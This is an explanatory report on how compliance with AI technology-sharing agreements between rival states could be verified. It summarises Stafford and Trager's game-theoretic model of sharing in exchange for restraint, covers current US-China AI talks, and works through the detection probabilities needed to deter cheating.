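# Verifying compliance and detecting large-scale cheating in AI technology-sharing agreements

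## What a technology-sharing agreement is, and two ways of checking it

A technology-sharing agreement is a bargain between two rivals, one of which is ahead in some technology. The leader shares part of what it has discovered, and in return the laggard agrees not to develop another, more dangerous technology. The best-known precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons renounced them and secured access to civilian nuclear technology. Researchers have asked whether rivals in artificial intelligence could make a similar deal, and how closely each would have to monitor the other for the deal to last.

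Stafford and Trager (2022) worked out the AI version in *The IAEA Solution*. (The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear power and inspects them for signs of a weapons programme.) In their version, the leader shares ordinary AI advances, and the laggard gives up the pursuit of transformative AI, a breakthrough large enough to change the strategic position of states. The leader can share technical designs, train the laggard's scientists, advise on how to run or regulate a system safely, or simply decide not to restrict exports. A real agreement would have to specify how much the leader must share. Stafford and Trager suggest that it might hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. The laggard need not give up all research. It might still work in neighbouring fields, as states without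 nuclear weapons may study nuclear power, provided the work does not bring it too close to the forbidden technology.

The leader wants this for two reasons. With the laggard out of the race, it can count on reaching transformative AI first. It also suffers fewer accidents, because fewer untested systems are put to use when only one party does the pioneering work. New AI systems sometimes do harm when they are first used, and the harm can reach people who had no part in building them. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, for example, trading algorithms drove a wave of selling that briefly destroyed over a trillion dollars of wealth.

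The laggard gains a growing stock of knowledge that the leader has already tested, without the expense of discovering it. It also benefits from the fall in accidents. But it makes a large sacrifice by giving up its own chance of coming first and accepting that a rival will, so the temptation to cheat remains after the parties sign.

### Where the United States and China stand

As of late November 2026, no public agreement between rival powers trades AI technology for restraint. The United States and China are discussing AI, but mainly its risks and how to warn each other of incidents. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, President Donald Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, which a technology-sharing agreement would require.

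At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent chaired a first session that month, and the two governments set the next one for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天 expected that round to cover a common classification of risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a voice for more countries, none of which involves a transfer of technology.

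Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains the understanding. Washington has moved away from sharing chips. It still licenses some sales to China, but on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, judged that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Anyone designing checks for a technology-sharing agreement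 therefore has no working AI case to learn from.

### Two ways to cheat

Each party owes something different, so each can cheat in its own way.

The laggard can secretly continue the forbidden research while still receiving the leader's technology. If the research succeeds, the laggard may overtake the leader, and if it fails, the transfers keep the laggard from falling further behind than it was at the start. Stafford and Trager describe two deterrents. Extensive use of a secret discovery would expose the research, so the laggard has to forgo most of the everyday benefit for as long as it wants to stay hidden. An experiment that goes badly wrong may also expose the programme.

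The leader can hide discoveries it has agreed to share. Stafford and Trager find this less troubling, for two reasons. First, the leader probably can't turn a discovery into commercial products without revealing it, so hiding it costs the leader money. Second, if the leader secretly moves closer to transformative AI, the laggard loses nothing it had not already conceded.

That reassurance is only partial. The laggard joined the agreement to receive knowledge, and a leader that withholds its best results shares less than it agreed to, whatever happens in the race. A state can also benefit from a discovery without putting a product on the market, by using the new technique in its intelligence services or armed forces, where outsiders may see little of it.

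### Small violations and large ones

An inspector verifying compliance checks that each party meets every obligation, including the small ones. An inspector can instead look only for large-scale cheating, meaning violations big enough to change the strategic position.

Suppose the laggard has promised not to train a certain kind of AI model. A team at a national laboratory might run a few forbidden experiments on chips it lawfully owns, or the government might build a hidden data centre with tens of thousands of chips and several hundred engineers. The hidden data centre is a covert project, meaning a concealed development programme that the agreement forbids. Analysts often measure the size of such a project in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Compliance verification has to catch both violations,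 while detection of large-scale cheating only has to catch the data centre.

The experiments are hard to find because they look ordinary from outside. The building, the chips and the staff are all legal, and only the content of the computation breaks the rules. An inspector therefore needs evidence of what ran on the machines, but states and companies guard that information. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, writes that states worry that rivals will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, while companies worry about losing the insights that give them their advantage.

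Technical methods can get round this. Harack reports a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data. But commercial firms designed the current form of this technology, known as confidential computing, for commercial purposes, and Harack doubts that it would withstand a determined attack by a great power.

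A cheater that builds a hidden data centre has to buy chips, draw power and recruit people. Stafford and Trager argue that hiring and purchases on that scale would probably be visible. An inspector can look for these traces without reading anyone's code. Satellite images, intelligence work and reports from employees can all help, and governments have used these methods for decades. Detecting large-scale cheating is therefore much less demanding for an inspector than verifying compliance. It may still be difficult, because a government that wants to hide a data centre will also try to hide the purchases.

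Actual proposals tend to mix the two kinds of checking. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, defines verification as checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips in use for several months. Inspectors would have two tasks. The first, which applies only to the biggest users, is to confirm that declared uses are what the party says they are and obey the rules. This is compliance verification. The second is to confirm that there is no undeclared large-scale use, whether in known data centres, in hidden ones or across large scattered collections of chips. This is close to detection of large-scale cheating.

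Their assessment of the available tools supports the view that the two tasks differ in difficulty. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need relatively little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work. Devices in or around the chips could show what a machine had computed, but cheaters will probably be able to circumvent them until engineers solve a long list of problems.

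Looking only for large-scale cheating is easier, but it assumes that small violations stay harmless. Stafford and Trager also suggest that a little cheating might help, because a laggard may join an agreement it would otherwise refuse if it expects to get away with small violations. This is plausible as long as dangerous results require great resources. But if a few experiments could uncover a method that sharply reduced the computing needed for transformative AI, even a small violation could be dangerous.

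The other doubt is that looking for large covert projects mainly protects the leader against the laggard. The agreement allows the leader to run enormous data centres, so their size is not evidence of cheating, and a discovery that the leader withholds may fit into a single document. The laggard needs some other assurance, such as a fixed schedule of transfers, which would let it at least count what arrives.

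### Why anyone would keep the agreement

No court or police force can compel a great power to honour an AI agreement, so the parties will comply only if it is in their interest. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, provides terms for describing when it is.

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no party can do better by changing its own behaviour if the others don't change theirs. For example, if everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Two states may race towards a dangerous technology even though both would prefer that neither did, because whichever stopped alone would lose.

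An agreement is self-enforcing when compliance is an equilibrium, meaning that each party does better by complying than by breaking the deal, even with no outside authority to enforce it. Such agreements usually hold because the parties value future cooperation. Each party may follow a trigger strategy, cooperating until it observes a violation and then stopping. Here the leader would stop sharing, or the laggard would go back to racing, and the prospect of losing the arrangement deters both from cheating. Stafford and Trager observe that lump-sum payments lack this property, since a laggard that already has the money can resume the race.

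A trigger strategy depends on what the parties can see. Under perfect monitoring, each party observes every relevant act of the other, while under imperfect monitoring it sees only signals that are sometimes wrong or missing. A violation can go unnoticed because a signal is missing. There can also be false alarms, which are signs of cheating when no one has cheated, and a party that reacts to one destroys an agreement that both sides were keeping. Some signals are ambiguous. A leader that has shared nothing for months may be concealing a discovery or may not have made one.

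People often say "perfect information" when they mean perfect monitoring, in which each party learns afterwards exactly what the other did. Game theorists use "perfect information" more narrowly, for games in which the players move one at a time and each knows every earlier move, as in chess but not poker. If rivals in a technology-sharing agreement decide at the same moment whether to comply this year, they lack perfect information, though they may still have perfect monitoring.

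### Four quantities

With imperfect monitoring, a would-be cheater has to weigh its chances, and the outcome depends on four quantities.

One is the gain from cheating, which is what the violator can expect to win if the other side does not stop it. A laggard's gain comes mostly from the final prize, because a discovery earns the laggard little while it must stay secret.

A party considering a violation weighs the gain against the detection probability, which is the chance that the other side finds a given violation within a stated time. The definition includes the time because a 90 per cent chance of discovery within six months is a serious obstacle to a project that needs two years, while the same chance spread over ten years may hardly hinder it.

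Another factor is what the laggard loses if it is caught. A leader that discovers a covert project can end its transfers and treat the laggard as a competitor again, but it cannot take back the knowledge it has already handed over. The penalty is therefore the loss of any remaining transfers plus the harm of a renewed race, and it is a weaker threat when little remains to be transferred.

The last quantity is the time left to respond. The response window runs from the start of a violation until it is too late to respond, and detection helps only if it leaves the other side enough time to act. The danger of detecting a violation too late is greatest in a breakout, a secret or sudden advance meant to win a decisive lead before the other side can respond. If the violator already has transformative AI when inspectors find its data centre, the threat to stop sharing is no longer effective.

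The size of a violation affects several of these quantities. A larger covert project could bring a larger gain and may reach its goal sooner, but it is easier to find. A few illicit experiments are hard to find but usually gain little. This is the reason for concentrating on large-scale cheating, and it is weaker wherever a project can be small enough to hide yet large enough to matter. Since no inspector can guarantee finding every such project, each government must also decide on a tolerated risk, meaning the chance of undetected cheating it accepts when joining or staying in an agreement.

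## A model in which sharing survives without full monitoring

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model mathematically when a technology-sharing agreement would be self-enforcing. They first assume perfect monitoring, then remove it for one side at a time. The paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still cites it under that year.

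### The rules of the race

The model has two states, and time passes in periods. Each state holds a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in units, and the leader starts at least one unit ahead. Every period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research.
2. Both states learn who has made a discovery and who has caused a failure.
3. Both learn whether either state has reached transformative AI. If one has, neither has any further moves.
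4. If one state is ahead, it decides how much knowledge to share, from nothing up to everything the other lacks.

In each period that a state does research, it has a fixed probability of making a discovery, which adds one unit to its stock. A laggard therefore always has some chance of overtaking a leader that is working just as hard.

Research also carries a fixed probability of failure, meaning an accident or other unintended harm from a new system. A failure harms each state equally, whichever of them caused it. Knowledge that the leader shares carries no such risk.

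Neither state knows how much knowledge transformative AI requires. Whenever a discovery takes either state beyond what anyone knew before, there is a fixed probability that it is the decisive one. If that probability is 10 per cent, the race lasts ten more such discoveries on average, but it could end with the next one or go on for fifty. Because the probability never changes, the expected number of remaining discoveries stays the same, and the states never reach a known last round, in which a threat to stop cooperating would have no effect.

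### The payoffs and the bargain

Each unit of basic knowledge produces a fixed total benefit in every period. The states split the benefit equally if both have the unit, and the leader keeps all of it if only the leader has the unit. When the leader shares a unit, it therefore loses exactly what the laggard gains. Any joint profit from the agreement must come from the laggard saving the cost of research, both states suffering fewer failures, and the leader no longer having to fear losing the race.

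In every period after the first state reaches transformative AI, that state receives a prize and the other bears a loss. Research costs 1 per period, and all other payoffs are measured in units of this cost. Both states value a payoff slightly less if it arrives one period later, and the fraction of its value that it keeps is called the discount factor.

Without an agreement, the states usually race. In what Stafford and Trager call a perpetual race, both do research until one wins. In a limited race, a state that falls too far behind drops out for good.

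Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it shares one unit of older knowledge, so the gap between the two states stays the same. The exception is the discovery that brings transformative AI, after which the leader shares nothing. Both states follow a trigger strategy in which they go back to racing permanently if the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or if the laggard does any research.

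Because the gap stays constant, the laggard can always resume the race with the same prospects as before. The threat that it will do so gives the leader a lasting reason to share.

### A worked case

Whether both states want this agreement depends on the size of the gap. Stafford and Trager illustrate this with the following values.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.95 |
| Chance of a discovery per period of research | 0.4 |
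| Chance that a discovery at the frontier brings transformative AI | 0.1 |
| Expected cost of failures to each state, per period, for each state doing research | 0.25 |
| Total benefit of one unit of basic knowledge, per period | 0.9 |
| Prize for reaching transformative AI first, per period | 1 |
| Loss for the other state, per period | 4 |

With these values, both states cooperate if the gap is two units. The laggard breaks the agreement if the gap is one unit, and the leader breaks it if the gap is three or more. When Stafford and Trager lower the loss from 4 to 1 and keep the other values the same, there is no gap at which both states cooperate.

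The paper plots these results as curves. The numbers in the next table are recalculated from the model's rules and reproduce the published pattern. A positive number means the state does better by keeping the agreement than by starting a race. For the leader, the comparison applies just after a discovery, when it must decide whether to share.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's net gain, loss of 4 | Leader's net gain, loss of 4 | Laggard's net gain, loss of 1 | Leader's net gain, loss of 1 |
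|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.1 | +2.5 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 | +5.9 | −1.6 |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 | +7.8 | −1.8 |

The laggard can either accept certain defeat or race, which means paying for research and risking more accidents. If defeat brings a loss of 4 in every period from now on, that is equivalent to a single loss of 80 today. A laggard one unit behind has about a one in three chance of avoiding this loss, which is enough to justify racing. At two units behind, the chance falls to about one in four, which is too low to justify the research costs and additional accidents.

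The leader weighs the loss from sharing against the danger of a race. If it hands over one unit, it loses half of 0.9 in every later period, a total loss worth 8.55 today. Avoiding a race is worth about 11.7 to the leader at a gap of one and 9.4 at a gap of two, so it shares in both cases. At a gap of three, avoiding a race is worth only 8.1, so the leader would rather keep its discovery and risk one.

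If the loss from defeat is lowered to 1, the laggard would now concede the race at any gap. But the leader also has less to fear from defeat. Even at a gap of one, avoiding a race is worth only about 7.4 to the leader, less than it gives up by sharing. High stakes can therefore make cooperation possible, because they give the leader a reason to share in return for the laggard's restraint.

Stafford and Trager call this pattern the Goldilocks effect because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. It appears when discoveries come quickly, the stakes of the race are high, any single discovery is unlikely to bring transformative AI, and the benefit of basic knowledge is moderate.

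When basic knowledge is worth less, a large gap is enough to prevent a race. With the other values of the worked case, a very distant laggard gives up even if it receives nothing, provided the benefit of a unit is below about 0.33. Between about 0.33 and 0.5, such a laggard would race if it received nothing, but even a leader with an enormous lead prefers sharing to the accidents that a second researcher would cause. Above 0.5, a leader that gets far enough ahead stops sharing. If the benefit is high enough, both states want their own knowledge so much that no gap allows an agreement.

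The size of the leader's gain from keeping the agreement matters for monitoring. At a gap of two, the gain is only 0.8, less than the cost of one period of research, so even a modest suspicion that the laggard is cheating could cancel it out.

### When the leader cannot see the laggard's research

In an extension called Hidden Research, Stafford and Trager let the laggard do research in secret. While the research is hidden, the laggard benefits only from the knowledge the leader has shared. It can reveal its research at any time and begin to use everything it has learned.

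Three things can still make the laggard comply. The first is the cost of research. A laggard that cheats starts paying for research immediately, while the prize may come much later or never. With a discount factor of 0.95, a gain that arrives in 50 periods is worth only about 8 per cent of the same gain today.

The laggard also receives the leader's basic discoveries whether or not it does research. In an open race, its own research would give it both useful knowledge and a chance of winning. Under the agreement, it gets much of that knowledge anyway, so secret research mostly adds a chance of winning. But the transfers also protect a laggard that cheats, because it still receives the leader's discoveries if its secret research fails.

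Accidents are the remaining restraint, because a single failure exposes the secret research and ends the agreement. If the chance of a failure is 5 per cent per period, the chance of getting through 25 periods without one is 0.95^25, or about 28 per cent. In the worked case, a leader working alone needs an average of 25 periods to reach transformative AI. A secret programme of that length would therefore probably come to light even without inspectors.

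This protection depends heavily on the failure rate. If the rate is 1 per cent per period, the secret programme has a 78 per cent chance of staying unexposed for 25 periods. If it is 10 per cent, the chance falls to 7 per cent. No one knows the right figure for advanced AI research, and it can't be derived from the worked case, because Stafford and Trager specify only the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost.

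A careful cheater could also lower the rate by testing on a small scale. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that secret tests would probably be less risky than open ones, but they do not expect this to change the result. They report that for some parameter values, the laggard would comply to save the money even if secret research never caused an accident.

For other values, cheating is the better choice. The leader can work this out in advance, so it refuses to share. In the model, poor monitoring therefore does its damage by preventing agreements, and an observer would see no violations.

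In Hidden Research, an agreement remains possible when transformative AI is likely to take many periods, or when failures are very likely or very damaging. Each condition makes a secret attempt to win less valuable. The agreement is therefore weakest when transformative AI seems close and secret research seems safe, which is also when the leader would most want to be sure that the laggard is holding back.

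### When the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries

The opposite problem arises if the leader can hide its discoveries. The original agreement requires the leader to share a unit after each discovery, but a laggard that can't observe discoveries can't tell when a unit is due. In the Hidden Discoveries extension, Stafford and Trager replace this rule with a timetable under which the leader owes one unit every *K* periods, whatever it has discovered. The laggard only has to check whether each transfer arrives on time, and the agreement ends if one doesn't.

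The timetable creates a new danger, because discoveries arrive unpredictably. An unlucky leader keeps handing over old knowledge without making new discoveries, so the gap shrinks. If the gap has closed by the time a transfer is due, the leader has nothing left to share. The laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or dishonest, and it has to end the agreement either way. If it accepted bad luck as an excuse, a dishonest leader could claim it at any time.

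In the worked case, the leader makes a discovery every 2.5 periods on average. If it owed one unit every two periods, it would be promising more than it could expect to produce, and would eventually run out unless transformative AI came first. If it owed one unit every three periods, its lead would grow on average, but it could still miss a transfer through bad luck. For example, starting from a gap of two, it would miss its third transfer if it went nine periods without a discovery, which has a probability of about 1 per cent. Counting all the other ways it could run out, an honest leader has about a 17 per cent chance of eventually missing a transfer, ignoring the possibility that transformative AI arrives first.

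A slower timetable makes such accidents rarer, but it also gives the laggard less and lets the gap grow. In the worked case with perfect monitoring, a leader three units ahead no longer wants to share. A good timetable therefore has to be slow enough for an honest leader to keep, but not so slow that the leader gets too far ahead to want to share.

In the numerical analysis, this kind of agreement can hold when basic discoveries are moderately likely and moderately beneficial, and any given discovery is unlikely to bring transformative AI. The rest of the model suggests that these conditions matter because the leader cannot keep to a useful timetable if discoveries are too rare, and is reluctant to share them if they are too valuable. If transformative AI could come at any moment, the laggard can't count on many transfers before it loses the race.

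The model also makes the laggard's job easier than it would be in practice. Stafford and Trager assume that both states agree on what counts as a unit of knowledge, but they don't say how to measure one. A real leader could deliver documents on every due date but fill them with minor results. The laggard would then need experts to judge how useful the documents were, and perhaps some idea of what the leader was holding back.

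### Why paying the laggard can fail

Instead of sharing its technology, the leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. One advantage is that the gap between them grows with every discovery, so the laggard becomes less likely to rejoin the race after an unexpected event. Stafford and Trager find that such payments work for some values of the model's parameters, including some for which sharing does not.

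In other cases the growing gap destroys the deal. Suppose the laggard would give up racing without any payment once it was five units behind. The leader could then safely stop paying at a gap of five. The laggard knows this, so at a gap of four it may prefer to race while it still has a chance, especially if the next discovery is likely to come soon. The leader foresees that payments won't prevent a race at a gap of four, so paying at a gap of three is less worthwhile. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, back to the first payment, so the two states never make the deal.

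The strength of this reasoning depends on how quickly discoveries arrive. If the next discovery will take 50 periods on average, a laggard at a gap of four can expect a long series of payments and may be content to wait, but if it will take two or three periods, the payments will soon end. Fast discoveries don't cause this problem under a sharing agreement, because the leader shares a unit each time and the gap stays the same.

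Sharing can therefore succeed where payment fails if basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. Someone who expects transformative AI soon should see less advantage in sharing, since the laggard would benefit from the transfers only briefly before losing the race.

Stafford and Trager also mention, but do not analyse, a middle course in which the leader lets the laggard use its systems over the internet without revealing how they work. The laggard would get some of the technology's benefits but learn little that helped it to resume the race, and the leader could cut off access at any time. This arrangement might therefore have the same weakness as payments.

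### Could a little cheating help?

Stafford and Trager suggest that the chance to cheat a little might win over a reluctant laggard. This requires a violation that benefits the laggard a lot and harms the leader little, and the worked case shows that such a violation may be hard to find. At a gap of one, the laggard is 4.1 short of accepting, so the chance to cheat would have to be worth at least that much to it. The leader can lose only 3.1 before it too would prefer a race. Much of what the laggard hopes to gain by cheating is a better chance of reaching transformative AI first, which lowers the leader's chance by the same amount. Cheating on a scale that would attract the laggard might therefore drive the leader away.

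The argument is more convincing when the laggard is almost willing to sign anyway, or when small-scale research brings benefits that don't threaten the leader, such as training scientists or keeping a laboratory open. In such cases, though, the parties could simply permit the research, as they might permit research in neighbouring fields. The leader would then know what to expect and would not have to wonder whether a small violation was part of a larger one.

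### What the result rests on

Stafford and Trager show that technology sharing doesn't always need perfect monitoring to survive. They searched by computer for combinations of values at which neither state would break the agreement, and found some for each extension of the model. A government can't tell from this whether the United States and China are in one of the favourable cases, because nobody can measure the chance that the next discovery brings transformative AI or how much a state would lose by coming second.

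The model assumes that both states know how far apart they are when the agreement begins, but in practice this gap is uncertain. In the worked case, an error of one unit is enough to prevent a deal, because a leader that was two units ahead but believed it was three ahead would refuse to share. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Trager, 2024) describes how such errors can also increase danger. An actor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, whereas one that learns it is far behind may give up the race.

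Each extension also hides information from only one side. In Hidden Research, the laggard can still see whether the leader is sharing as it should, and in Hidden Discoveries, the leader can still see whether the laggard is doing research. Real rivals would face both problems at once, and each could make the other worse. A leader that missed a transfer might be unlucky, dishonest, or secretly punishing the laggard for research it suspected but couldn't prove. The laggard would also have an unusually good opportunity to cheat when an unlucky leader's advantage was shrinking. The separate results don't show that an agreement could survive both kinds of secrecy together.

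In both extensions, the player that can't observe the other directly still gets some information. Stafford and Trager describe monitoring as "non-existent for one of the players", which is true only of direct observation. A leader that can't see the laggard's research still sees the laggard's accidents, and would notice if the laggard made extensive use of knowledge that the leader had not shared. When it is the laggard that can't see discoveries, it still knows whether each transfer has arrived.

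These events reveal much of the cheating that inspectors would otherwise have to find. When the laggard causes an accident in Hidden Research, the leader knows for certain that the laggard has cheated. Real evidence is rarely so clear, because a power failure at a data centre or a strange burst of activity on financial markets might have many causes, and the laggard would deny responsibility. General results on noisy signals show how such doubts weaken an agreement.

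Stafford and Trager accept that the parties need some information about each other. A state with no expectations about its rival's behaviour could not make its own cooperation depend on what the rival does. In some models where rivals choose only once, such as one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016, more information makes the race more dangerous because each competitor learns exactly what it must do to beat the others. In a repeated game, information also lets a state punish violations, so it can help both sides.

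*The IAEA Solution* also simplifies accidents by giving every state the same fixed failure rate, whereas real states can choose how careful to be. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies that choice in a companion model, in which states may deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. If the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. A cheating laggard could show similar patience by running fewer and safer experiments to avoid exposure. This would slow its progress, but the leader could no longer rely on an accident to reveal the programme.

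A more recent model shows how secrecy can weaken restraint when accidents don't reveal the secrecy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. When the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can hold each other to a safe pace without sharing any technology if this risk is high enough, but they race if it is low.

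That restraint becomes harder to sustain when each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time before deployment. A firm that speeds up in secret can build a larger lead before its rival can react, and a longer delay makes this more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that hidden capabilities create no risk until the firm deploys them, so secret work can't cause an accident that reveals it, unlike in Hidden Research.

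The two models are compatible. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes no technology transfers that a cheater could lose, and they don't claim that secrecy always makes restraint impossible. They wrote about firms, though they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But their result suggests that the optimistic findings of *The IAEA Solution* depend partly on secret research being dangerous enough that the danger leads to its discovery.

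Stafford and Trager's model allows agreements without perfect monitoring, but they write that some ability to verify compliance, or at least to detect cheating on a grand scale, "will often be beneficial, even necessary, in the real world". They expect some states to accept a higher risk of being cheated than others, and they call the degree of verification that cooperation requires an important topic for future research.

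## How much detection deters cheating

We can get a first answer to the question Stafford and Trager left open by comparing what a party gains by cheating with what it loses if the other side finds out.

### A single decision

Suppose a party decides only once whether to comply. It receives C if it complies, T if it cheats without the other side noticing, and R if the other side catches it. T is larger than C, or there would be no temptation, and R is smaller than C. If the detection probability is q, cheating brings (1 − q)T + qR on average. Complying is at least as good if

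q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The threshold is the gain from a successful violation divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from getting caught. It is 50 per cent if the gain and loss are equal, 10 per cent if the loss is nine times the gain, and 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the loss.

The detection probability needed to deter cheating therefore varies between agreements and between stages of the same agreement. Suppose T is 10, C is 6 and R is 2, which gives a threshold of 50 per cent. Late in the agreement, when few transfers remain, R might rise to 5, which would raise the threshold to 80 per cent. A leader that spreads its transfers over many years keeps the penalty heavy for longer.

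To use the formula, an inspector must also know how much another government values success and fears exposure. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) models verification as a game between Blue and Red, in which Blue sees only noisy evidence of what Red has done and may be unsure of Red's payoffs. One earlier approach, which Weissenberger calls ad hoc, dealt with that uncertainty by maximising "excess deterrence". In practice this suggests a safety margin. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent, an inspector should aim for more than 60.

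### When the agreement continues

Most agreements last for years, so a cheater risks losing the cooperation that would have followed. Suppose each party receives 2 per period when both comply and 1 when both race, while a party that cheats while the other complies receives 3. Each party discounts future payoffs by a factor d per period. After any alarm, both parties race permanently from the next period on.

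This example sets d = 0.9 and assumes for now that there are no false alarms. Cheating for one period gains 1 immediately. If the other side detects it, the cheater loses 1 in every later period, and those losses are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9 today. Complying is therefore at least as good if 9q ≥ 1, which requires a detection probability q of only about 11 per cent. With the same payoffs and a single decision, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

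Now let f be the chance of a false alarm in each period when both parties comply. Call the value of the continuing agreement V and the value of a permanent race W. A party that complies receives 2 today, and tomorrow it faces either the agreement again or a race:

V = 2 + d[(1 − f)V + fW].

Since a permanent race pays 1 per period, W = 1/(1 − d). Subtracting W from both sides and rearranging gives the amount a party loses when the agreement ends:

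V − W = 1 / (1 − d + df).

Cheating for one period adds 1 to today's payoff and raises the chance that the agreement ends from f to q. Complying is at least as good if the expected loss covers the gain:

d(q − f)(V − W) ≥ 1.

Putting in the expression for V − W gives

q ≥ 1/d − 1 + 2f.

A party that planned to cheat in every period would face the same threshold.

With d = 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the required detection probability is 21 per cent. False alarms count twice in the formula because they weaken deterrence in two ways. A party that complies may lose the agreement anyway, so only the difference between q and f discourages cheating. False alarms also shorten the agreement's expected life, so a cheater has less to lose.

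| Discount factor | Detection needed, no false alarms | Detection needed, 5% false alarms | Average payoff per period, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | impossible | – |
| 0.7 | 43% | 53% | 1.90 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 21% | 1.69 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 11% | 1.17 |

If q equals f, the alarm is as likely to sound when a party complies as when it cheats. The left side of the inequality is then zero, and cooperation fails however patient the parties are. An inspector who raised alarms by tossing a coin would therefore not deter any cheaters, even though the inspector would catch half of them in any given period.

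The last column of the table shows how much false alarms reduce the payoffs of parties that never cheat. At d = 0.9, the average payoff falls from 2 to about 1.69, which removes almost a third of the benefit of cooperating instead of racing. A false alarm rate of 5 per cent ends the agreement after 20 periods on average. Patient parties are easier to deter, but false alarms harm them more because they care more about the distant future, by which time the agreement will almost certainly have collapsed.

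### Races that end

A permanent race is an extreme response to one alarm. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) showed that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the basic version, the players see each other's actions, so they never punish each other by mistake. When the evidence is noisy, they can, so the length of the punishment matters a great deal.

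*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that restrict their output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls if one of them overproduces but also if demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then restrict output again.

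In equilibrium, no firm cheats, and every firm can work out that the others haven't, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms go through with them because each member would have a reason to overproduce if the cartel excused low prices. For the same reason, two states complying with a self-enforcing AI agreement would have to respond to alarms that both believed to be false, which would be hard to explain to a parliament or a ministry of finance.

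In the numerical example, ending the race after a fixed number of periods reduces the harm from false alarms, but it also reduces what a cheater loses, so the detection probability has to be higher. The results below use d = 0.9 and a 5 per cent false alarm rate.

| Length of the race after an alarm | Detection needed | Average payoff per period |
|---|---|---|
| 4 periods | 42% | 1.87 |
| 10 periods | 27% | 1.77 |
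| Permanent | 21% | 1.69 |

Better detection therefore helps even when an agreement is already stable, because it lets the parties forgive sooner. Green and Porter also note that a cartel may do best to give up some profit in normal times, because it then needs fewer or shorter price wars. Rivals in AI could similarly forbid only the most dangerous research, which would leave them less tempted to cheat.

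Some of Green and Porter's conditions are hard to meet in AI. Their model assumes a stable industry, so firms can return to their earlier positions after a price war. A temporary AI race would change the gap between the leader and the laggard, and one side might reach transformative AI before the race was due to end. The firms also all see the same price, so they agree on when a price war begins and ends. States often rely on secret intelligence, and if only one state has seen the evidence, the other may mistake a justified response for a violation. A joint inspection report would be closer to a public price, because both states would see it.

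### How strong the evidence should be

Inspectors can change q and f, which have been fixed so far, by deciding how much evidence justifies an alarm. Suppose they combine all their evidence into a single score. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 if a party complies and on 2 if it cheats. If any alarm leads to a permanent race and d is 0.9, each of the following rules deters cheating.

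| Score that sets off an alarm | Detection probability | False alarms | Average payoff per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 1.41 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 1.83 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 1.99 |

The rule that catches the fewest cheaters is the best of the three for parties that want the agreement to last. It catches cheaters just often enough to make cheating unprofitable, and it almost never punishes an innocent party. But a cheater would go undetected for about six periods on average, which could be too long in a race for transformative AI.

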